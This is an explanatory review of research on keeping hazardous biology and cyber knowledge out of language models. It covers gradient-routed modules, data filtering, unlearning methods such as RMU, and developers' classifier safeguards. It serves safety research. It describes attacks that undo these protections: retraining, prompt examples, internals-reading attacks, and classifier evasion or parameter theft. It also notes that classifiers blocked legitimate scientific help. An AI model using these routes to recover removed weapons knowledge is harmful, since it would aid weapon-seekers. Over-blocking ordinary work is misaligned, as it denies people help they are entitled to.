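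- For text labelled as biology, it adjusted only the reserved parameters and left the rest as they were.
- For a tenth of the other text, it switched the reserved parameters off, so that the model learned to work without them.
- For everything else, it trained the whole model in the usual way.

After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero. Unlabelled biology would end up in the third group. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, it responds most strongly to biology text and receives most of the updates from it, even without a label. In a separate experiment with English and Spanish children's stories, the researchers left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After the reserved parameters were deleted, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. With an ordinary filter, leakage of missed text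 is 100% by definition. The method's leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

The main experiment trained a model of 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, of which 3.7% came from biology articles. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a weak filter that dropped biology articles and a strict one that also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. All the models trained for the same number of steps. The team drew a compute curve for each kind of test article, starting from an unfiltered model of 34 million parameters, the smallest of four. The table gives the compute penalties, and in its first row higher is better.

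| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography, history | −10% | −15% | 5% |

Differences between percentages close to 100% look smaller than they are. SGTM's 99% is a 100-fold slowdown, compared with 20-fold for the weak filter, so SGTM removed considerably more biology knowledge than either filter. The exact factor is uncertain because a figure rounded to 99% could mean a slowdown of anywhere from 67-fold to 200-fold, and because a 100-fold slowdown extrapolates below the smallest of the four unfiltered models.

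SGTM reduced capability on neighbouring subjects five times as much as the weak filter did. Shilov and colleagues nevertheless describe SGTM as offering a better trade-off, which is accurate for the comparison they made. They compared models at equal loss on the neighbouring subjects, so they matched the finished SGTM model with a filtered model partway through its training. At that point SGTM had forgotten more biology. But a developer with a fixed amount of compute would train either model to completion, and the finished model with the weak filter retains far more medicine and chemistry.

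The filtered models did better than the unfiltered model on general subjects because they trained on other articles in place of the missing science. SGTM trains on everything, so it had no such gain, and it did slightly worse than the unfiltered model on general subjects. Shilov and colleagues give this penalty as 5% in one place and 6% in another. The gap between SGTM and the weak filter on general subjects is therefore about 15 points, measured in compute. That would be a serious loss for a large model, but we don't know how much of the gap would remain at larger sizes. The filtered models' gain would shrink if the removed subject made up less than 3.7% of the text, as weapons-related knowledge probably does.

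Deletion is optional, so a developer could keep the full model for vetted users and release the reduced one to everyone else. But the full model was also poor at biology, with a penalty of 85% before deletion, because biology text had been able to adjust only a small fraction of its parameters. Looser versions of the method, which let biology text adjust some shared parameters, made the full model much better at biology, and deletion still removed most of that ability.

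### One module for each subject

Roland and colleagues, most of them at the company AE Studio, collaborated with Anthropic to build on this work with a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). For each restricted subject, GRAM adds a small group of new units, called a module, to every feed-forward block. Their main test used an 800-million-parameter model with four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. The training text contained 16 billion general tokens and about 40 million from each restricted subject.

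When the model trains on virology text, the virology module always learns from it, but the shared parameters learn from only some of it. In the main test, they learned from a random half of the virology batches. For a fifth of the general text, the program also switches on a module at random, so that the model's general ability doesn't depend on which modules are present. After training, the developer can switch each of the four modules on or off, which gives 16 combinations from one training run. To get the same 16 by filtering, a developer would have to train 16 models.

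In the main comparison, the team tested five of these combinations, one with no modules and four with a single module, against five separately filtered models. They also ran the model with all four modules on, a combination not used in training, and it performed the same on virology as with the virology module alone. If the other combinations work as well, the saving in training compute grows quickly with the number of subjects, because each new module doubles the number of available versions.

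### What GRAM costs in harmless subjects

In an early test on children's stories with a 26-million-parameter model, Roland and colleagues found the following compute ratios, where 1 matches the unfiltered baseline.

| | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| One GRAM model | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

On general stories, GRAM's penalty was about 6%, compared with 4% for filtering, and the error margins overlap. Removal appears weak at 0.77 because a story about aliens uses nearly the same language as any other story, so a model can predict most of it without having read any alien stories.

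In the 800-million-parameter test, filtering scored 0.99 on general text, averaged over its five models, and GRAM came close to the unfiltered baseline. Roland and colleagues report that GRAM did better than the filtered models on the subjects it was supposed to keep. They attribute this to overlap between subjects, because GRAM trained on all four while each filtered model trained on at most one. The training recipe may also have helped, since GRAM trained on the restricted text three or four times as often as its share of the data would imply, with less general text to compensate.

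The developer can choose how strictly to separate the subjects. Roland and colleagues tested this on the children's stories by varying how often restricted text could adjust the shared parameters. When restricted text never adjusted them, the model scored 0.90 on general stories and 0.69 on removed topics. When it always did, the scores were 0.97 and 0.89. Better removal lowered the general score by about seven points in this small model, and no setting gave both the highest general score and the lowest score on removed topics.

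The number of modules mattered less. Increasing it from 4 to 20 left general performance at around 0.88, although the removed topics became somewhat easier to predict. The total amount of restricted text stayed the same, so each module had less to learn from.

### The compute GRAM needs

The researchers matched GRAM's training compute to that of the unfiltered baseline. An active module adds about 10% to the feed-forward parameters, so they trained GRAM on slightly less text to offset the extra computation. The reduction was probably small. Each module in the 800-million-parameter model has 49 million parameters, about 6% of the total, and in this setup a module was active for a little over a fifth of the training text, so the average overhead was about 1.4%. The compute ratios already include the effect of this overhead.

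Active modules also add compute whenever the model answers a user. With one module on, the model needs about 6% more compute per token than an ordinary model, and with all four on, about 25% more, judging by the number of parameters. Anthropic estimates that its production classifiers add roughly 1%. The public version would have every module off and need no extra compute, while the fullest version for vetted users would have all four on. Few users would need all four subjects, and a company can serve every group with a single model instead of keeping several loaded on its machines.

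In most of these tests, a simpler method matched filtering almost as closely as GRAM did. Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text only, froze it, and then trained a small add-on for each restricted subject, using a standard technique called LoRA. This method needed no changes to the main training run, but performance fell in every subject when all four add-ons were active.

GRAM's other advantage appeared when labels were missing. The team removed half the labels at random from the training data of a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering and the add-ons both had to treat unlabelled text as general text, and the model then scored 0.85 on the removed subjects. With GRAM it scored 0.60 on those subjects and 0.96 on general text, compared with 0.99 on general text for filtering. This result required shrinking the modules to about an eighth of their usual relative size and making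 the shared part slightly smaller. Real labelling errors are unlikely to be random, since a classifier tends to miss the same kind of document repeatedly. The researchers list this as an open question.

In the same experiment, a model filtered with perfect labels scored 0.92 on general text, lower than the 0.99 for a model whose filter missed half of the restricted text. Roland and colleagues attribute the gap to useful knowledge carried over from the restricted text. If they are right, even text that makes up 1% of the total can affect performance on other subjects. But models the same team filtered with perfect labels averaged 0.99 at 800 million parameters, so the effect may be specific to one setup.

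### Seven sizes

To test the effect of scale, Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They increased the training text in proportion, from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens, and added 1% restricted text each time. At each size they compared an unfiltered model, GRAM, the add-ons, and a filtered model that kept only virology.

With all three methods, performance on general tasks and virology stayed close to that of the unfiltered model at every size, while performance on the removed subjects fell further behind as the models grew. Further training on a small sample of the removed text also recovered less of the knowledge in larger models. Part of that trend comes from the test design. The sample was always about half a million tokens per subject, while the amount of restricted text in training grew about a hundredfold from the smallest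 model to the largest, so the simulated attacker had a smaller share of that text at larger sizes.

GRAM broke the pattern at 5 billion parameters, where it scored unusually well on virology. The researchers attribute this to their training settings and expect that better-chosen settings would bring GRAM back in line with filtering. They trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, compared with three at the smaller sizes, so the results for the two largest sizes are the least certain. These sizes are also the closest to those of the models that companies sell.

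Rathi and Radford's results show a trend in the same direction as those of Roland and colleagues, although the two studies used different subjects, data and filters. Shilov and colleagues' leakage measurements also fit the trend but cover only very small models. None of the three studies tested whether the trend continues for models hundreds of times larger. Rathi and Radford suggest that it might reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages that a filter misses.

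### Next-token loss and entangled knowledge

Most figures in the three studies measure how well a model predicts the next token. Shilov and colleagues adjusted their models' outputs before measuring, because deleting parameters can make a model give extremely low probabilities to a few tokens, which raises the average loss without removing much knowledge. They also checked that the extra loss was spread across biology text. Neither step shows whether a biologist would notice the difference in practice. Rathi and Radford came closer to real use by testing models on exam questions and written answers, but only at 1.8 billion parameters.

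Commercial models also go through extensive further training before release, to make them follow instructions and reason through problems. Roland and colleagues don't know how this would affect GRAM. Instruction training could, for example, spread restricted knowledge from a module into the shared parameters, or make the model rely on modules that the public version lacks. The researchers also say that putting GRAM into production would take significant engineering effort. Anthropic has not used it in any production model and says it is unsure whether it ever will.

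Anthropic also warns that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly, whether it filters text or confines the knowledge to a module. Lisp and Spanish were easier to separate than most subjects because Lisp has its own syntax and Spanish has its own vocabulary. Biology is harder to separate, and removing it from a small model trained on Wikipedia set the model back in medicine, chemistry and environmental science by between 7% and 67%, depending on the method. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous is probably even more entangled with knowledge of how to make a vaccine against it.

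## Experiments on unlearning after training

Unlearning takes much less compute than filtering or removable modules, so its main drawback is the loss of harmless knowledge along with the harmful.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to estimate the compute used for unlearning. The basic unlearning run on Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion parameters, took 90 steps, each on a batch of 40 passages of 256 tokens. If every step read one such batch of forbidden text and one of ordinary text, the run processed about 1.8 million tokens, less than a millionth of the 2 trillion tokens in Gemma's pretraining. Finding good settings took many attempts, but even 100 would come to only about 0.01% of pretraining. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) calls this kind of unlearning computationally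 expensive, which can only be true in comparison with methods that do no further training.

Other parts of unlearning cost more. A developer needs a test of whether it worked, and the first version of one such test, WMDP, had 4,157 questions and cost more than $200,000 to develop. But unlearning saves a developer from training two models, because vetted users can still use the original.

### How RMU works

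The method that Rathi and Radford used for comparison is RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it together with the test. RMU changes the activations in one middle layer of the model, and the procedure has five steps:

1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model for reference.
2. Pick a random direction, u, and a number, c, that sets how far to push. Both stay fixed throughout.
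3. Run the model on a passage from the forget domain and measure how far its activations are from the target c · u.
4. Run the model on a passage of ordinary text and measure how far its activations have moved from those of the frozen copy.
5. Adjust the parameters slightly to shrink both distances, and repeat with new passages.

Written as a formula, the quantity that training reduces is

L = average of ‖h(t) − c · u‖² over forget tokens + α × average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over retain tokens

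Here h(t) is the list of activations at token t, h₀(t) is the same list in the frozen copy, and α sets the weight on ordinary text. Suppose a layer had only two activations instead of thousands, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, so the target would be (6, 8). If the activations on a word about viruses were (1, 2), the first term would be 5² + 6² = 61, and training would push them strongly towards the target. If the activations on an ordinary word had moved only from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1), the second term would be 0.01 × α, and training would barely change them.

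The later layers then receive large, meaningless activations whenever the text concerns the forget domain, and can make little use of them. Dang, Pham and colleagues argue mathematically in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that this lowers the model's confidence in the tokens it predicts. Only three layers need adjusting, which saves memory.

The choice of ordinary text largely explains the side effects. For the forget domain, Li and colleagues used the papers from which WMDP's biology questions were generated and relevant passages from the code site GitHub. They had also collected harmless biology and cybersecurity text to use as the ordinary text, but RMU worked better when the two sets of text were very different, because similar text tended to reteach the model what it had just lost. They therefore used Wikipedia text, which means nothing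 in the formula specifically protects harmless virology.

### The first results

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models that were among the strongest of their size at the time. Random guessing would score 25% on every test in the table.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
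| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

In biology, RMU removed between 82% and 89% of each model's accuracy above chance, about twice the share that O'Brien and colleagues' document filters removed. It lowered MMLU scores by one or two points and hardly affected conversation. An earlier method, LLMU, lowered Zephyr's WMDP biology score by 4 points and its MMLU score by 13, and left the model nearly useless in conversation.

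Li and colleagues reported that MMLU scores held up in college biology and college computer science but dropped sharply in virology and computer security. These drops were not obvious from the MMLU averages. If all 57 subjects counted equally, losing about 28 points in each of those two subjects and none in the other 55 would lower the average by only one point. The researchers concluded that RMU "unlearns too much". They didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general capability.

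### Testing the neighbouring subjects

Most later papers on unlearning still use MMLU to measure how much harmless knowledge a model loses. *ICCU* (2026), for example, pools the questions from all 57 subjects, and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) also uses MMLU. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, instead wrote a test of safe knowledge closely related to the domain being unlearned. They had GPT-5.2 sort WMDP's questions into 25 categories per subject and write four safe questions for each category, on topics such as how a virus works or how to diagnose an infection.

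They compared RMU with four other methods. ELM trains the model to answer as a novice would, and NPO treats the forbidden text as an example of what not to write. SimNPO is a simpler version of NPO, and OrthoGrad removes the part of each adjustment that would interfere with ordinary text. The table gives the biology results, and its "after attack" column shows the highest WMDP score that any of three kinds of prompt attack produced.

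| Model and method | WMDP biology | After attack | MMLU | School and college biology | Neighbouring safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 69% | – | 60% | 75% | 100% |
| RMU | 25% | 28% | 40% | 38% | 26% |
| ELM | 33% | 49% | 54% | 66% | 48% |
| NPO | 29% | 54% | 49% | 54% | 36% |
| SimNPO | 26% | 60% | 37% | 42% | 29% |
| OrthoGrad | 27% | 62% | 54% | 62% | 38% |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 66% | – | 59% | 72% | 98% |
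| RMU | 32% | 36% | 58% | 69% | 47% |
| ELM | 27% | 54% | 53% | 46% | 28% |
| NPO | 25% | 52% | 42% | 37% | 26% |
| SimNPO | 46% | 41% | 47% | 60% | 67% |
| OrthoGrad | 31% | 47% | 53% | 58% | 36% |

With RMU, Zephyr lost one point on MMLU, three on school and college biology, and 51 on the neighbouring questions, so even MMLU's biology subjects did not capture most of the damage. Nine of the ten unlearned models scored below 50% on questions that the originals had answered almost perfectly. The exception, SimNPO on Zephyr, also removed the least WMDP knowledge. The gap was similar in cybersecurity, where ELM lowered Llama's MMLU score by 6 points and its score on neighbouring security questions by 59.

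The size of these drops should be treated with some caution. Each set has only 100 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about five points, which is small enough to confirm the large falls but not to rank methods with similar scores. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but only language models, including the one that wrote them, checked the biology questions. Oddly, the original Llama got every question right on a test meant to be of doctoral difficulty, but only 75% on school and college biology. The questions may be easier than intended, or the wording of the options may give the answer away. If so, the low scores after unlearning probably mean the model can no longer make sense of text resembling the forget domain, rather than that it has lost particular facts. Either way, it would serve a user with a harmless question badly.

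The results also depend heavily on tuning. For Zephyr, Diamant and colleagues used the RMU model published by the method's inventors. They tuned RMU for Llama themselves, and Llama's MMLU score fell by 20 points in the biology test. In the cybersecurity test it fell to 23%, below chance, so that run ruined the whole model. A team with more time might have found better settings, but a developer who unlearns a new model would also have to search for them.

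Example questions in the prompt could reduce or worsen the loss of harmless knowledge. When the prompt began with other safe biology questions and answers, Zephyr with ELM rose from 28% to 93% on the neighbouring questions, but its WMDP score also rose from 27% to 47%. The model still had both harmless and hazardous knowledge, and the same examples helped it recover both. With those examples, Zephyr with RMU fell from 47% to 25% on the neighbouring questions. A biologist in a long conversation about viruses might therefore get worse answers from an RMU model than someone who asks one isolated question.

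These models date from 2023 and 2024, and *UnlearningSoup* also uses Zephyr. The leading open models of 2026 contain far more knowledge of specialised biology, so they have more of it to lose. Diamant and colleagues didn't test any filtered model on their questions, so the comparison with filtering is incomplete. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models lost at most 1.7 points on MMLU, but RMU on Zephyr would look just as harmless by that measure.

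### How quickly the knowledge comes back

Rathi and Radford measured how much further training it takes to undo each form of removal. They took their medical models, filtered or unlearned, and trained them on medical papers until they predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. For every model they chose the learning rate that got there fastest. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model unlearned with RMU needed

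- 13 times fewer tokens than the model trained with token removal,
- 3 times fewer than the model trained with token masking, and
- 1.5 times fewer than the model trained with document filtering.

Before this retraining, the RMU model had a much higher loss on medical text than any filtered model, but its loss fell steeply almost as soon as retraining began. RMU had made the knowledge harder to access more than it had removed the knowledge. As models grew, the retraining needed to recover the knowledge, as a share of pretraining, shrank for every method, and fastest for RMU.

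The advantage over document filtering is modest, at 1.5 times. According to Rathi and Radford, O'Brien and colleagues found their filtered models about ten times as robust as models with the best safeguards added after training, but O'Brien's team used larger models and removed knowledge about weapons instead of medicine.

Lee and colleagues tested whether a better unlearning method might close the gap. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model further until its outputs were practically indistinguishable from the oracle's, which is the best result unlearning can achieve when judged by outputs alone. When they trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the oracle learned it. A newly initialised model that they had trained to imitate the oracle learned Korean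 about as slowly as the oracle did. The bilingual model's faster relearning therefore came from what its parameters still held from the original training.

### Paying for the effect more than once

Retraining can restore unlearned knowledge, and how much this matters depends on who can retrain the model. If a developer publishes the parameters, anyone can restore the knowledge, and the developer can't remove it from other people's copies. Honest users would still have the weaker model unless they retrained it too.

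If a company keeps the model on its own machines but lets customers fine-tune it, it can repeat the unlearning afterwards. Li and colleagues assume that it will, so they leave fine-tuning after unlearning out of the threats they consider. Each unlearning run takes a millionth of the compute used for pretraining, so it would take thousands of repeats to match the 0.83% that O'Brien and colleagues used for filtering. But each repeat needs new tests and may undo the fine-tuning the customer wanted. For example, a vaccine company that fine-tuned a model on virology would get back a model that had lost some of its virology knowledge.

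Customers who can't retrain the model can attack it only through the prompt. In Diamant and colleagues' biology tests, RMU resisted attacks best, with scores of 28% and 36% after the strongest attack, while models unlearned with the other methods scored between 41% and 62%. Most of those scores came from an attack that reads the model's internals, which customers can't do. In this setting, one unlearning run may be enough until the next model, and the main drawback for the developer is that the model gets worse at neighbouring subjects.

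### Training a new model to imitate the unlearned one

The result with the newly initialised model suggests that distillation could be a more durable but much more expensive method. Distillation trains one model to reproduce the probabilities that another, the teacher, gives to each possible next token. If the teacher has gone through unlearning, the new model learns the general ability that shows in the teacher's outputs, but not the knowledge that remains in the teacher without showing there. Developers already distil large models into small ones, so a developer that plans to do this anyway could unlearn first at little extra cost.

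Starting from random parameters takes about as many training steps as pretraining. To save compute, Lee and colleagues damaged the unlearned model only partly and then repaired it by distillation. Their method, UNDO, sets the student's starting parameters to

θ_student = (1 − α) × θ_unlearned + α × β × N

where N is random noise and β sets its strength. In this formula, α is the degree of damage. At α = 0 the student is identical to the unlearned model, and at α = 1 nothing of that model is left. Distillation continued until the student had recovered at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain domain, or had seen the whole pretraining collection once. The method therefore accepts a loss of up to 5% in harmless performance.

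Lee and colleagues measured robustness on a scale where 0 means as easy to undo as ordinary unlearning and 1 means as hard to undo as retraining on perfectly filtered data. For the models trained on English and Korean, robustness rose roughly in proportion to compute. For models trained to forget multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction, it rose faster at first. With α at 0.6, the repair needed about 35% of the pretraining text for the language models and 20% for the arithmetic models. The strongest setting matched perfect filtering with 60–80% of the compute needed to retrain on filtered data.

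That saving is probably smaller than it looks, because Lee and colleagues measured it in training steps. In each step the teacher model also processes the text, which by the usual rule of thumb adds two operations per parameter to the student's six. If every step covers the same amount of text, 60–80% of the steps would take about 80–107% of the operations. The method's clearer advantage is that it needs labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

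The researchers didn't have the compute for that much distillation on a real model. They repaired Gemma 2 2B with 300 million tokens, 0.015% of its pretraining text, which took about seven hours on one Nvidia H200 chip. This was still more than 160 times the text in the basic unlearning run. The table shows how MMLU accuracy after the repair fell as the damage increased.

| Damage (α) | MMLU after repair |
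|---|---|
| 0 | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% (chance) |

Lee and colleagues used 0.25 for their main test on WMDP, where MMLU was 4.88% lower on average. The resulting models resisted retraining better than those that had only gone through unlearning, but after counting the loss on MMLU, the trade-off was about the same as with other methods. They attribute this to too little distillation and expect large developers to do better because they have the compute and the original text. At the 35% that the language models needed, repairing Gemma would take about 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times what they used.

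## What developers report about choosing between classifiers and filtering

Large developers have the compute and the original training text that Lee and colleagues lacked, and several have filtered data for their own models. They publish little about the results, mostly short statements without figures. These statements deserve some weight because the people making them have seen the experiments. But outsiders can't repeat those experiments, and each company has an interest in defending the safeguards it has already chosen.

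### Anthropic's case against filtering

In early 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained in a post on X why the company had decided against filtering as its protection against chemical and biological weapons. He acknowledged that filtering is appealing because a model that knows little about a subject can't help much with it, even if an attacker tricks the model or steals its parameters.

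But Anthropic found that removing only text directly about these weapons had a fairly small effect on what its models could do in this area. Broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved these results, but would probably have meant removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry text. The models would have been much less useful to scientists, and it wasn't clear to Anthropic that the reduction in risk would be worth the loss.

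Wei's account mixes experimental results with forecasts. The main drawback in his argument, the loss of scientific usefulness, is a forecast. He gave no figure for it, and his wording suggests that Anthropic never trained a model with a filter as broad as he thinks would be necessary.

His result for narrow filtering is consistent with the experiment Chen and colleagues had published a few months earlier, although the two accounts sound very different. A 2.9-point fall on WMDP may encourage a researcher testing whether filtering can work at all, but it may seem far too small to someone who has to keep a model from giving real help with a weapon.

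Wei also expects filtering to lose value as models do more of their own research with tools, because a model that can search the web doesn't need to remember what it finds there. He said Anthropic tried to filter this kind of data too, but that didn't give enough assurance. People discussing his post went further, arguing that even a perfectly filtered model could find dangerous information by searching, so its developer would still need to monitor what it reads and writes. They concluded that the filter is unnecessary if the monitoring works.

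That conclusion depends on how well the monitoring works. Classifiers miss some attacks, and anyone who steals the model's parameters can run it without a classifier. Filtering would still limit what these attackers get, but only where the missing knowledge is hard to find by searching.

Wei's last reason was that classifiers are easier to adapt to new threats and attacks. Anthropic estimates in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that it can often fix a weakness in its classifiers within 1 to 10 days, though an attack that exposes a more basic flaw may take weeks or months to address. A developer that discovers a gap in its filter after pretraining has to train the model again or resort to unlearning.

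Fable 5's biology classifiers later gave some support to each side. At launch they blocked much of the scientific help that Wei had wanted to preserve by not filtering, but Anthropic could loosen them without retraining the model. If Anthropic had filtered out biology just as broadly, it would have had to teach the model what was missing.

The same safeguards report describes costs not included in the compute overhead figure of about 1%. Besides its live classifiers, Anthropic runs more powerful ones on past traffic, where delay doesn't matter. Its staff manually vet users who need an exemption. It also pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for new attacks, and offers rewards of $1,500 to $26,000 for reporting an attack that works across a whole subject. Nobody has published the total cost, and most of it recurs for as long as the models are in service.

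Anthropic also states that its production classifiers are smaller than the ones it tested in a large public challenge and have a lower target for false positives. It warns that the production system may therefore be less robust than the challenge results suggested. The company accepted this possible loss of protection in return for lower compute and fewer wrongful refusals.

### Kyle O'Brien's reply

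Kyle O'Brien, who led the 2025 experiments on filtering whole documents, replied to Wei in a personal capacity. He was glad that Wei had shared Anthropic's experience, but thought that others needed more evidence before changing their minds about filtering in either direction.

Wei hadn't said how much harmless knowledge the models lost for each reduction in dangerous capability. O'Brien asked about that, and whether Anthropic had used a simple word list or a filter with several stages. He also asked whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones from the same field, or repaired the damage afterwards by training on extra safe text. His other questions were whether the tests were exam questions or long practical tasks written by experts, and whether Anthropic had run all the experiments behind the statement or extrapolated from simpler ones.

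The answers could change the conclusion. O'Brien's models lost little harmless knowledge, and he credits replacement with avoiding most of the harm to general biology. If Anthropic skipped that step, its filters may have looked more damaging than they needed to be. The choice of tests could also weaken O'Brien's case, because his evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. A filter that lowers scores on those questions may do much less to limit a model that can search during a long task.

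A large company could afford small experiments of this kind. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, one of O'Brien's training runs would cost roughly $31,000. Anthropic could publish a series of such runs, with and without replacement, without revealing much about its commercial models. O'Brien said that EleutherAI and another group, Geodesic Research, wanted to measure how the effect of filtering changes with model size but didn't have the compute. Other teams have run experiments on models of up to 5 billion parameters, but these only partly show how the effect changes with size.

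His strongest argument concerns who bears the cost. Wei's reasoning treats the loss of biology and chemistry as a loss to everyone, but perhaps only a small group of scientists needs the most sensitive knowledge, while the risk of misuse comes from the general public. O'Brien suggested that a developer could pretrain one model on filtered text and then split it into two versions:

- The general version would go through the usual final training and serve more than 99% of users. It might be useful up to the level of a first-year doctoral student.
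- The specialist version would first train on the text that the filter had removed, along with other sensitive material, and would be open only to registered users such as biologists.

This would take far less compute than pretraining two models. In O'Brien's study, the blocklist alone removed about 8.5% of the documents. If those were of average length, training on them once would add about 8.5% to the pretraining compute, while a second full run would add 100%. The developer would also have to repeat the final training and keep two models available to users.

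It is unclear whether the specialist version would catch up with a model trained on everything from the start. O'Brien presented his filtered models' slow relearning as an advantage because it hinders attackers, but it would also make it harder for the developer to restore the knowledge. The developer would have much more text to work with, however. The documents removed in O'Brien's study would have come to roughly 47 billion tokens, more than 150 times the amount he used to test relearning. He says a filtered model can learn the subject given enough data, but he gave no measurement of how much is enough.

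Anthropic's system already includes a register of sorts, because Anthropic can switch off the classifiers for vetted users. This requires no second model or extra training. The split model's main advantage over this arrangement is that the general version would still lack the knowledge if someone evaded the classifiers or stole its parameters. Whether that is worth the extra compute depends on how likely those events are, which neither Wei nor O'Brien estimated.

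Both men limited their claims. Wei wouldn't rule out filtering for other dangers, such as text about methods for controlling AI systems, where little of the information has a harmless use. O'Brien expects it will be hard to remove a subject precisely with simple filters.

By autumn 2026 O'Brien's view of tools had moved closer to Wei's. He wrote that filtering alone can't make a model safe once its parameters are public, because attackers can retrain it or put the missing documents in the prompt, and he worried that his 2025 paper had been too optimistic. In that paper, he and his colleagues had argued that a model with a search tool would add little danger, since a person could use the same tool without the model. O'Brien now thinks this reasoning suited the chatbots of 2025. He can write code himself, but AI agents that run his experiments day and night still help him a great deal, and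 they might similarly help an attacker who has the right documents. He concluded that developers who publish their models need better protection against retraining. These developers can't use Wei's preferred solution, a classifier, because they can't enforce it on someone else's machine.

### Whether Anthropic filtered the training data of Claude Opus 4

One participant in the discussion of Wei's post claimed that Anthropic had already tried filtering on a commercial model, removing some weapons-related text from Claude Opus 4's training data in the hope of keeping the model below the threshold for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. That threshold concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to the participant, the filtered model was still not conclusively below the threshold.

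Anthropic's documents confirm the outcome but not the filtering. The Claude Opus 4 system card reports that Anthropic could not rule out ASL-3 capabilities and applied the protections as a precaution. In one trial, small groups had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with ordinary internet access scored 25% on average, and people who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had set 2.8 as the highest acceptable ratio and judged this result too close to that limit to rule out the risk.

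Anthropic mentions several methods for cleaning and filtering training data, including classification and the removal of duplicates, but doesn't name weapons as a target. "Classification" could mean a weapons filter or a check on writing quality. The six measures in Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards plan don't include data filtering, though the plan mostly covers what happens after training.

The test results don't settle the question either. Claude Opus 4 beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than Claude Sonnet 3.7. A narrow filter might cause a dip like that in an otherwise stronger model, but so might chance, and Anthropic considers the grading of this test unreliable. If the claim is true, it supports Wei's account, because Anthropic would have applied a filter to one of its largest models and still needed classifiers. If it is false, Wei's account may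 rest on experiments with much smaller models.

The system card is also relevant to his argument about tools. Anthropic gives its models search and research tools when it tests them for dangerous knowledge, and trial participants could use these tools too. A filter would therefore have to bring a model below the threshold even when the model can look up what it doesn't know.

### OpenAI's 16%

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the largest published figure for the share of compute that a company uses for safety checks. The post announces two open text classifiers based on Safety Reasoner, an internal tool. OpenAI says that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches.

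OpenAI's figure is a share of a total that presumably includes the safety reasoning itself, so it isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 1% compute overhead. If safety takes 16 units out of 100 and the guarded model takes the other 84, the overhead is 16/84, or 19%. This conversion is uncertain because OpenAI doesn't define the total.

The 16% is also a maximum. OpenAI often launches a model with strict policies and uses relatively large amounts of compute to apply them carefully, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. Safety Reasoner checks images and videos as other models generate them, and the launches behind the 16% may have included image or video products. Anthropic's estimate is for text alone.

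Safety Reasoner reads a written policy together with the text to be judged and reasons in words before giving a verdict, whereas a classifier can produce a score in one reading. OpenAI can change the policy faster than it could retrain a classifier, and without thousands of new labelled examples, but every check takes more compute and time. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than its open reasoning models, so the main benefit of the extra compute is flexibility.

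To limit the expense, OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner as the second check in its cascades for biology and for subjects such as self-harm. Safety Reasoner sorts the guarded model's outputs into detailed categories that determine how the system responds. OpenAI uses this arrangement for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, among others. Safety Reasoner sometimes runs in the background so the user doesn't have to wait.

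The share could reach 16% even with a cascade. If reviewing an exchange took half as much compute as producing it (an invented figure), an overhead of 19% would mean that Safety Reasoner reviewed roughly 38% of the traffic. That is plausible for a new product with strict policies on many subjects, but far above the 5.5% that Anthropic's probe, which covers one group of subjects, passes on for review. The two companies may therefore use similar amounts of compute for similar work.

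### Developers that filter

OpenAI also filters its training data. Goldman (2025), in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, quotes the company's description of how it made gpt-oss, a pair of models with public parameters. OpenAI reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o to remove harmful text before training, especially "hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Reusing a filter spreads the cost of building it over every model that uses it. Filtering hasn't replaced screening at OpenAI, which still pays to run Safety Reasoner on the models it hosts.

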